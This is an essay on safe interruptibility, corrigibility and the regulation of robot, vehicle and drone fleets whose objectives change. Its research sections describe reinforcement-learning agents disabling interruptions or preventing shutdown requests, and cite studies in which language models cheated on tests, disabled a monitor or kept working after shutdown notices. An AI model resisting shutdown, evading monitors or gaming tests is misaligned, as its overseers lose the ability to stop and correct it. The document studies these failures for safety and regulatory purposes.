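A robot waiting in front of a fire door breaks no rule in its filter, so somebody has to notice it and tell it to move. People can react to harms that nobody foresaw, but a stop button protects them only if it works and the robots haven't learned to keep anyone from pressing it.

Engineers know how to connect the stop signal to the motors so that the learned policy can't cancel it, and a new reward doesn't change that connection. Training a policy that doesn't avoid being stopped is harder, because a stopped robot usually earns no reward, and reinforcement learning favors behavior that avoids that loss.

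*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent will avoid being interrupted. The agent crosses a simulated warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a corridor where it has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted, which holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. A button away from the direct route turns the interruptions off. Of two standard algorithms trained on the same reward, A2C learned to detour to the button and press it, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions.

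The difference comes from how the two algorithms learn. A2C estimates the value of a situation from what happens afterward, which in the corridor includes the interruptions. Rainbow estimates a value for each action and uses the highest one as the value of the situation. When an interruption holds the agent in place, Rainbow lowers its estimate for staying put, not for walking on, so it values the corridor as if the agent were never stopped there. This works only if the software records the action the agent carried out rather than the one it proposed, and Leike and colleagues had to change their code to do this.

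### Two cars on a narrow road

In a team, one agent can also learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for passing, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him.

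Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely. It receives a small penalty for the short gap, but Adam no longer slows it down. Adam's brake still works and his car would obey it at once, so a test that counted obeyed commands would show no problem. But when it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely.

A change of objective can create this behavior. Suppose Bob's car loses 1 point for each minute it follows too closely and 4 points each time Adam brakes. If Adam brakes once every five minutes, Bob's car loses 0.8 points a minute from the braking, so it loses fewer points by keeping its distance. If the owner then doubles the value of time, the loss from braking rises to 1.6 points a minute while the penalty for following too closely stays at 1, and a car that learns from Adam's interruptions will start to tailgate.

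### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined safe interruptibility for a single agent in 2016. Under their definition, the agent must learn a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. That definition doesn't carry over to a team, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle on a best policy for all of them.

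El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn instead of by what they end up with. Let θ be the probability that an interruption takes effect when something triggers it. Their definition has two conditions. The agents must keep trying every action in every state, even as θ approaches 1. And each update to an agent's stored values Q must not depend on θ:

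P(Q′ = q | Q, s, a, θ) = P(Q′ = q | Q, s, a).

Here Q′ is the value table after the update, s is the state and a is the action the agent learns about. More frequent interruptions can change which situations the agents experience, but not what they learn from a given situation.

Agents that learn values for joint actions can meet this definition. Each stores a value for every combination of actions by the whole team and updates it by

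Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·)],

where α is the learning rate. If Adam brakes, Bob's car updates only the entry for "Adam brakes while I do this". The reward and the next state depend on the actions and not on whether Adam or his car chose them, so the entry for "Adam drives on" stays correct.

Two gaps remain. First, interruptions still affect how often each entry is updated, and El Mhamdi and colleagues note that this can push a team toward one of several stable outcomes. For example, a supervisor who often stops robots on the left side of an aisle could influence which side they all learn to use. Second, when agents choose actions by predicting what their teammates will do, interruptions can still influence their choices through those predictions.

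Most large teams can't store a value for every joint action, so each agent learns only about its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such independent learners can fail the definition even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. If the second agent prefers 1 but picks at random 20 percent of the time, it picks 0 in 10 percent of rounds. If a supervisor forces it to pick 1 in half of all rounds, it picks 0 in only 5 percent. The first agent then earns a point half as often when it chooses 0, and it can't tell that a supervisor is the reason. Similarly, if a supervisor often stops other robots in one warehouse aisle, a robot could learn that the aisle is slow and avoid it.

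The fix is to tell every agent, at the end of each step, whether anyone interrupted any member of the team. The agents then discard the steps with an interruption and learn from the rest. Discarding experience can mislead a learner. If the company deleted every step that ended at the loading bay, the robots would conclude that they can't reach it. The proof avoids this problem because interruptions in the model depend on the situation and the chosen actions, not on how the step turns out.

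Pruning discards much of a large fleet's experience. If each of forty robots has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted at each step, the fleet loses 33 percent of its experience, and if the chance is 5 percent, it loses 87 percent.

### Retraining under a new reward

These conditions don't depend on what the reward is for, so the proof still applies if the company retrains its robots for hospital work with the same learning rule, signal and pruning. A reward penalty doesn't give the same guarantee, because its effect depends on the other weights in the reward.

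However, pruning works only if the new reward doesn't itself depend on interruptions. Suppose the hospital adds a bonus at the end of each shift for time spent moving, based on a total the robots can't observe. Pruning removes the steps in which someone stopped a robot, but the stop still makes the later bonus smaller, so the robots can again learn that stops reduce their reward.

Whether agents are safely interruptible also depends on the learning algorithm. Leike and colleagues list policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. PPO and its team version, MAPPO, are policy-gradient methods, so the proof doesn't cover many of the teams in current research. The proof also assumes that agents use lookup tables and see the whole state. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a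 network may adapt too closely to the states that interruptions push it into.

The theorems guarantee very little about a policy that has already finished training. A network bought from a supplier may have learned to avoid supervisors under a training rule that nobody recorded. Further training under a better rule wouldn't strengthen that habit, but a short run might not remove it. Brown and Young's maze agents, for instance, still assigned value to features of their original target after retraining.

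Even robots that have learned nothing about interruptions can also end up where stop commands can't reach them. If the new objective favors a route through an elevator without radio reception, the robots will take it whether or not anyone wants to stop them. Safe interruptibility requires only that robots don't adapt to being stopped, so a fleet can meet that requirement and still be hard to stop.

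### After the override ends

A robot that stops on command can still cause an accident when it resumes control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated drone flying among other aircraft. The drone's information about those aircraft is often outdated or missing, so its policy keeps a memory of what it has observed. During an override, a pilot or an automatic system steers, and the policy's memory keeps updating from maneuvers the policy didn't choose.

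The interruptions left less usable information in the memory and raised the risk of a collision after the drone regained control. The drone's first actions took it onto a different path, which disturbed the memory further. Conrad and colleagues tried three networks that receive information about the interruption. The best one had 74 percent fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network, and it performed no worse without interruptions.

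This problem could grow when a fleet moves from a warehouse to a hospital, even if its policy stays the same. If hospital staff stop the robots ten times as often as warehouse supervisors did, ten times as many handovers can go wrong. Policies that compute each action only from current measurements, as many short-range avoidance systems do, don't have this weakness.

### When waiting for a person pays

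Some designs try to give the agent a reason to accept a stop instead of keeping it from noticing stops. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to show when such a reason exists. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version in which the robot can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait for a person's answer, or turn itself off.

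Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. The expected values are

act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,
turn off: 0,
wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best to wait for the person's decision because it might be wrong about whether an action is good. The person would know, and would allow a good action and block a bad one.

Now the company installs a new objective, and the robot treats it as certain that the action is worth +10. If the person wrongly blocks 10 percent of good actions, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. So the robot prefers to bypass the switch, even though neither the person nor the switch has changed.

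More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good, g its gain, l the loss if it is bad, and e the share of good actions that the person wrongly blocks. If the person catches every bad action, waiting is better than acting when

(1 − p)l > e·p·g.

If a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 20, and the human wrongly vetoes 10 percent of good actions, the robot waits if it is less than about 95.2 percent sure that the action is good. If the hospital doubles the gain from urgent deliveries, that threshold falls to about 90.9 percent. Multiplying gains and losses by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so an owner who changes the reward affects deference only if the ratio of gain to loss changes.

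A policy trained on a fixed reward has no uncertainty about its objective, and neither does a network that takes reward weights as input, since it uses whatever weights the owner enters as if they were correct. A robot running either one can still benefit from waiting when the person sees something it doesn't, such as a patient behind a door. However, Nayebi cites a result that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less likely to wait.

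### Goals that include accepting correction

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to secure deference without relying on doubt. The method turns an ordinary goal into a *corrigible* one, which gives the agent no reason to avoid updates, such as a shutdown or a new objective, that arrive through designated channels.

It first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. It then pays the agent for each action as though it had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

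R(s, a, accept) = Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δ,
R(s, a, refuse) = Q_G(s, a, refuse).

Here Q_G is the agent's prediction of its future reward under the original goal. The agent receives this added reward when it chooses the action, before anything happens, and doesn't count later added rewards.

Suppose the direct route to a target is worth 10 points if nobody stops the agent, and a detour that prevents stop requests is worth 8. If a request arrives half the time on the direct route, an agent that accepts requests earns 5 points there on average under the original goal. With δ = 1, the new reward is 11 for taking the direct route and accepting requests, 10 for taking it and refusing them, and at most 9 for the detour, so the agent takes the direct route and stops if asked.

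Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update. The proof requires that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself and that the environment responds to the agent in the same way whichever goal it has. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so doesn't reduce performance. For example, a fleet could take a route outside radio range if it is just as fast as the route inside it.

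In the first test, an agent in a grid had to cross a tile that triggers a shutdown request with 90 percent probability. The table gives the percentage of the 64 training runs that produced each result.

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused a request | Prevented requests beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 78 | 11 |
| Large reward for accepting | 9 | 75 | 11 |
| Agent unable to refuse | 0 | 0 | 63 |
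| Corrigibility transformation | 89 | 0 | 3 |

The agents that couldn't refuse requests would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only obedience, but most of them prevented requests from arriving.

The second row probably understates what a simple bonus can do. Accepting shutdown earned 128 points and reaching the goal only 32, so a fully trained agent should have accepted. All the agents had started by practicing routes on which they refused, and the later training may have been too short to undo this. In a second test, where the agent gathered fruit, a large bonus led it to accept 96 percent of updates, compared with 98 percent with the transformation. But the bonus also made the agent pass up adjacent fruit to seek out updates.

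The update in the fruit test changed the agent's objective by replacing its policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Hudson measured whether the agent accepted this change, but not whether the new policy would accept another. A fleet owner faces the same question because the transformation applies to one goal at a time. If the owner installs a new reward without transforming it, the new goal has no built-in deference.

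Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When the instructions mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 percent of cases. When the instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1 percent. The models still cheated about 92 percent of the time, and the monitor caught nearly all of it.

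All of these tests involve single agents, and the two-car example suggests a problem for teams. Bob's car could accept every command addressed to it and still gain by keeping Adam from braking, because the transformed reward removes only the loss of reward from updates to Bob's own car. Hudson extends the method to agents that an agent creates. A similar extension might work for teammates, but nobody appears to have tried it.

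### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate utilities, ranked from most to least important. They reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. If the task utility U₅ always lies between −B and B, one of the conditions is

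α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

Suppose the bound B on task utility is 10, the weight on deference is 43, and the other weights are 30, 22, 21 and 1. The right-hand side is 42.5, which is less than 43, so the condition holds. If a new objective lets the task utility reach 50, the right-hand side rises to 82.5 and the proof no longer applies, even though nobody changed the weight on deference. The company can avoid this by scaling every new task reward to fit the old bound. The bound is a single number that someone can check before installing the new objective, unlike the balance between a penalty and a reward.

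In Nayebi's game, the best policy is to wait for approval of every action, which would be hard to do in a busy fleet. Twelve robots each making three decisions a second would need 36 approvals a second. The company would have to ask for approval of larger choices instead, such as a whole route, and the guarantee would cover only those choices.

The version for longer tasks can apply only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, whereas typical values are 0.95 or higher. A robot with a discount factor that low would give little weight to anything after its next step. The limit follows from the theorem's requirement that three safety margins, computed from the weights, each be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, and the sum is always more than four times α₄.

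Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop deferring, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The proof concerns arbitrary agents, such as one an attacker has rewritten, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee for a particular fleet.

### Do most objectives give a reason to avoid shutdown?

Owners need such designs if, as a long-standing argument holds, most objectives work against deference. Hudson quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A switched-off agent can't pursue its goal, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on.

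Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2021. Suppose shutting down leads to one final outcome and staying on leaves five others within reach. If every ranking of the six outcomes is equally likely, shutdown has a one-in-six chance of ranking first. The theorem uses similar counting to show that, in environments with suitable symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a later result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers many decision-makers whose objective someone can reset. A retargetable fleet resembles these, except that its owner doesn't choose objectives at random.

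Clark defends a version of the argument that doesn't rely on counting goals. If an agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, any chance that people will override it makes it less likely to succeed, so it has an incentive to reduce that chance. Even a goal of protecting human welfare doesn't remove this incentive, because an agent can make an override less likely without hurting anyone. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't show how strong the incentive is, so it can't be used to predict what a particular agent will do. The incentive has no effect where reducing the chance of an override would hurt the agent's goal more than help it.

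In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the argument proves much less than its supporters need, because showing that something would help an agent reach its goals doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other values count against it. An agent that also cares about what people want may likewise accept a shutdown that hinders its task.

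Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent that would rather continue may change its mind when someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which treats every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. Thorstad argues that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because it is new to them.

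That reply works better for language models than for delivery robots. The idea of a legitimate request appears often in the human writing that language models are trained on, while a small navigation network is trained only on its own sensor readings and rewards. Such a network can't reason about its own shutdown either, but Bob's car doesn't need that ability to learn by trial and error that tailgating increases its reward.

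Both papers also ask about a much larger danger, whether AI systems would resist control to the point of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects critics to grant that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. In one experiment that Thorstad reviews, three of thirteen language models continued working after a shutdown notice in 88 to 95 percent of cases. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 0 and 2 percent for two of them, but only to 72 percent for the third. A hospital has reason to worry about far milder behavior, such as a robot that picks routes where nurses rarely stop it.

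The debate also affects how much performance an owner should give up for deference. Thorstad criticizes a method that trains agents to have no preference between operating for a short time and a long time. In a grid game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time. Losing those coins may be justified if agents often resist being stopped, but not if a clear instruction would have been enough.

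### Measuring deference in a team

No published experiment appears to have measured deference in a team of agents before and after a change of reward. The closest results come from single agents, proofs about lookup tables, and language models given new instructions.

Even recent tests tend to measure only obedience. *ShutdownMod* (2026) checks whether language-model agents comply when a shutdown request interrupts a software task. It doesn't test whether they try to prevent the request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

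A simulator would be enough for a first test with robots. Experimenters could train one team under the old reward and another under the new one, then check whether a supervisor's presence changes the second team's behavior more than the first's. They would have to track the whole team, because the robot that changes its behavior may not be the one the supervisor stops.

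## What current law requires when an approved system is repurposed

Approvals usually cover a system for a stated purpose or operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, traffic and other conditions in which someone has shown it to be safe. A company that moves its warehouse robots to a hospital therefore has to check whether its approval still applies. Changing the purpose or domain can reopen the approval, but changing what a learned policy maximizes often doesn't, because most rules cover changes to a machine or its surroundings, not to its reward.

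### How the AI Act ties duties to a purpose

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, and a system's risk class depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Carrying goods through a closed warehouse and carrying blood samples past patients are different purposes, even if the same network does both. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

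A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list, which includes safety components in road traffic management, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under other EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tightened the definition of a safety component. A component counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system meant only to optimize performance has no safety function, so a traffic-signal controller trained to shorten queues would count only if its failure were dangerous. Its supplier could argue that failure would not be dangerous because a separate device already prevents conflicting green lights.

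Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes a system's provider and takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of one that was not high-risk in a way that makes it so. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the assessed purpose.

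Suppose a city buys a signal controller sold for planning studies and connects it to live traffic lights. If that makes the system high-risk, the city becomes the provider. The original supplier then has to share technical documents and known failure modes, and give the city access for testing. For a team of learned policies, this could include the reward weights and the partners used in training. But the supplier doesn't have this duty if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so the city could be responsible for a policy whose training history it can't see.

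CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. The purpose of a network that takes reward weights as an input can be similarly hard to determine, because its owner can give it a different objective every hour without changing the software.

Under the Act, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale isn't a substantial modification if the provider defined the change in advance and documented it for the initial assessment. A frozen network with a menu of reward weights doesn't keep learning, but the general definition of substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned, so switching between planned weights probably wouldn't count as one either.

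The Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. It also requires human oversight to be effective, and a regulator could apply that requirement to robots that avoid their supervisors. But the measures the Act lists mostly concern what a person can understand and do while overseeing the system.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

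The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponed rules include those on human oversight and on who becomes the provider.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
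| AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, such as road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. If a company lawfully sold one unit in time, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. The exemption depends on the design, so it's unclear whether a new reward would end it. It is easier to argue that retraining the network changes the design than that entering a different reward weight does. Many traffic-signal systems would have to comply by August 2030 anyway, because public authorities use them.

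### Delivery robots as machinery

The July 2026 change that matters more for delivery robots moved machinery into a section of the EU AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. They don't have to reflect Article 25, so a hospital that gives its robots a new purpose wouldn't become their provider under that article.

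The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive in January. Under it, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine or the affected part. A physical or digital modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The hazard or risk must also require either new protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

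If the hospital retrains its robots to deliver faster and they start cutting corners, the retraining is a digital change that increases the risk of a collision. If the robots then need a new protective device that involves changing their safety controls, the hospital legally becomes the manufacturer. If the existing safety filter is enough, it probably doesn't, even though the policy itself is less safe.

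Moving the robots to a hospital without changing them isn't a modification, although patients and wheeled beds are new hazards. The hospital would have to check the intended use stated in the manufacturer's instructions and assess the risks to its staff under workplace safety law.

The regulation has stricter requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behavior. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The requirements probably cover a fleet that keeps training on hospital data, but it's less clear whether they cover a network that was frozen before sale.

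The regulation also treats a group of machines as a single machine if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole toward the same end. This could describe twelve robots under one fleet controller. It probably doesn't describe two companies' robots that only share a corridor, so neither company would have to assess both fleets as one machine.

The United States has no comparable approval for ordinary delivery robots in warehouses and hospitals. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious recognized hazards, and manufacturers mostly follow voluntary standards.

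### Road permits and the Waymo case

California's rules for driverless cars are more explicit about the operating domain. The latest version is dated April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer must describe the domain, submit evidence that its cars are safe within it, and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. Most manufacturers need 50,000 miles of testing for a first permit and 25,000 miles to change the permit's operating conditions later.

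The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve an amended permit before a manufacturer makes any of these changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new vehicle make or model
- different days or hours of operation

The list doesn't include a new driving policy, a new reward or a larger fleet. A company could lower the weight on red lights, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did in simulation, without making any of the listed changes. Other rules could still apply. The company has to certify that its cars are designed to follow traffic law, and the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresented safety information or deployed functions it hadn't disclosed, though the DMV would first have to learn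 about the change.

The robotaxi company Waymo has expanded its domain in steps. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), Waymo started with San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2024, more of the San Francisco Peninsula and San José in March 2025, and further areas and a new vehicle in November 2025. In August 2026, the commission approved the updated passenger safety plan for the November expansion.

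San Diego's transit agency objected that Waymo's cars could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff replied that safe operation on public roads was the DMV's responsibility and outside their review. The objection concerns the fleet as well as the individual car, because dozens of stopped cars can close a road. The DMV can limit a fleet's size as an enforcement measure, but expanding a fleet isn't on its list of changes that need approval.

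In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The restriction took effect on November 11 and, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), covers both the deployment and driverless testing permits.

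KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the DMV as calling Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, which evidently hadn't solved the problem. The freeway restriction stays until Waymo shows that its new corrections work, while rides on city streets continued. Potter adds that Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

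A hospital could similarly keep robots out of the emergency department but let them work elsewhere. This is a sensible response to a hazard confined to one place, such as freeway construction. It would be less effective if the cause were a reward that makes a policy push past obstacles too readily, because the same policy would still control the cars everywhere else. The news reports don't suggest that this was the cause, or that Waymo had changed its cars' objective. The case shows how a regulator can limit where a system operates, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the reward changes.

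California also has one of the few legal requirements that a whole fleet defer to instructions. Since July 2026, manufacturers of lighter driverless vehicles have had to certify that they can direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message. Testers can easily time the response, but like testing a stop button, this only measures whether the vehicles obey.

European approval of automated vehicles also depends on a stated domain, but the European software rules cover changes that California's list omits. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, counts a change of configuration parameters as part of a software update, and the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects an approved system. A company that sent new reward weights to its cars would probably have to make that assessment, but there might be no update to assess if an operator chose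 among weights already stored in the car.

### Drones

If the hospital adds drones to carry medicine between buildings, they will often fly beyond the operator's sight. In the EU, such flights usually need an authorization based on a risk assessment of the particular operation. The operator has to apply again after a significant change to the operation or its safety measures. Switching from office supplies to urgent medicine on the same route might not seem significant, even if the company doubles the weight given to speed in the drones' objective.

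EU rules also let countries designate U-space, airspace where drones need a flight authorization before takeoff and receive information about nearby traffic. These services replace some of the conventions a team of drones would otherwise have to learn. A fleet loses this protection if it moves to airspace without them.

In the United States, operators under the standard rules for small drones need a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules for routine flights of this kind. Under that proposal, a delivery company could have no more than 100 active drones as a condition of the simpler of two approvals.

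In a 2024 concept paper on assessing learned components, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks developers to define the operating domain and show that the training data represent it. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later work, so it doesn't provide a finished method for assessing the teams in most MARL experiments. The July 2026 amendments also extended the range of future aviation rules that must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

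### Approving future changes in advance

US medical-device rules are the clearest working example of how to approve a range of changes at once. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a device manufacturer can submit a plan for later software changes along with its application. A robot that only carries samples and linen probably isn't a medical device, so the hospital fleet couldn't use this route directly.

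The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the procedure and the results meet the agreed criteria. The assessment of benefits and risks must also consider how the changes affect one another. This would be useful for a fleet, since giving urgent deliveries more weight and adding robots might each be safe alone but not together.

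A robot company could write a similar plan for the weight on urgent deliveries. The plan might allow any value from 1 to 2, require tests alongside every robot version in the building, and reject any setting that exceeds the collision limit. It would cover changes within hospital work but not the original move from warehouse to hospital, because the FDA expects planned changes to stay within a device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) likewise note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

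Most makers of AI-enabled devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to research covering 2023 to 2025 described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. There is therefore little experience of how well these plans prevent harm. Interest is growing outside the United States, though. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators finalized principles for the plans in August 2026.

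### Military use and exports

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If an army takes over a civilian fleet and uses it only for these purposes, the Act stops applying to the fleet, even though this is a large change of purpose. The Act applies again if the fleet resumes any civilian work, even alongside military work.

Export rules cover some transfers of this kind by requiring licenses to send certain dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to another country. The rules also apply to software and technical information sent electronically. EU and US control lists include some drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight, along with related software. EU exporters can also need a license for an unlisted product if they know it is meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

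Export controls can apply to coordination software itself. The US list of military items has included flight-control systems that let drones in a swarm avoid collisions and stay together. A civilian delivery fleet needs similar abilities, so a feature that makes drones safer around one another can also make their software harder to export. Most warehouse robots would raise fewer export concerns, but a company selling its coordination software separately would need to check what else a buyer could run with it.

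These controls govern who receives a technology and what they may do with it. They don't involve testing whether a fleet still avoids people after its objective changes, and they generally don't apply when a company repurposes its own robots within one country.

### Changes that no rule clearly covers

The hospital fleet could go through several changes that affect safety without clearly triggering a new approval. The table uses EU rules, assuming the Machinery Regulation already applies.

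| Change | Closest rule | Why it may not lead to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Robots move to the hospital with the same software | Manufacturer's instructions and workplace safety law | Nobody has modified the machines |
| The company retrains them for urgent deliveries | Rule on substantial modifications | The existing protective devices may be enough |
| An operator picks new reward weights from a menu | The manufacturer's original assessment | The manufacturer planned for this choice |
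| Another company updates its robots in the same corridor | That company's duties for its own robots | The hospital's robots have not changed |
| The fleet grows from 12 robots to 40 | Rule on machines that work as a whole | Each robot is an approved model, and the manufacturer may have planned for growth |

The menu of settings is the hardest of these cases. A manufacturer has to assess the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse, so in principle it should consider every setting before sale. But a menu with three weights, each with five levels, has 125 settings, and if two groups of robots can use different settings, there are 15,625 combinations. A manufacturer might test a few dozen and describe the rest as variations within the approved range, although a small change in a weight can make an unsafe shortcut the higher-scoring option for a robot.

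A setting can also become dangerous after approval. Suppose the manufacturer tested "urgent" mode with its own robots, which yield at crossings. The hospital then brings in another company's robots, which don't yield, and an operator selects "urgent" on a busy night. Each company may have followed its own rules, and the operator chose a permitted setting, but nobody has assessed how the two companies' robots behave together in that mode.

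The new machinery requirements could help investigators after an accident because they must reflect the AI Act's rules on automatic logs. The Commission would need to ensure that those logs record the reward weights in use and the software versions of nearby robots, as well as the collision.

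## Building a certificate that covers more than one objective

A manufacturer that offers a menu of reward weights needs to show that every setting on it is safe. Engineers usually do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For the warehouse fleet, the claim might be that the robots collide at most once per thousand robot-hours. The evidence would be test records, and the argument would explain why those records support the claim. A certificate states the claim that an assessor has accepted, along with its conditions.

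Car makers will increasingly have to write such documents. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The draft rules required a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring after sale than on fixed pass/fail tests.

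### What the claim has to name

Because a change in any of them can make a safe policy dangerous, a claim about a learned policy has to name the objectives, partners, fleet sizes and physical dynamics for which someone tested it. The earlier condition J ≤ d then becomes

J(w, partners, n, dynamics) ≤ d,

where w stands for the reward weights and n for the number of robots. Dynamics include the load and the braking rate.

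Existing guidance covers only part of this list. Hawkins and colleagues split the top-level claim into one that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and one that it stays safe if it leaves that context. A warehouse robot would therefore need to respond safely if it were moved to a hospital. But their guidance deals with one autonomous system at a time and leaves out the extra problems that arise when several work together. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a standard for safety arguments about self-driving vehicles, does include vehicles in a team, such as a platoon.

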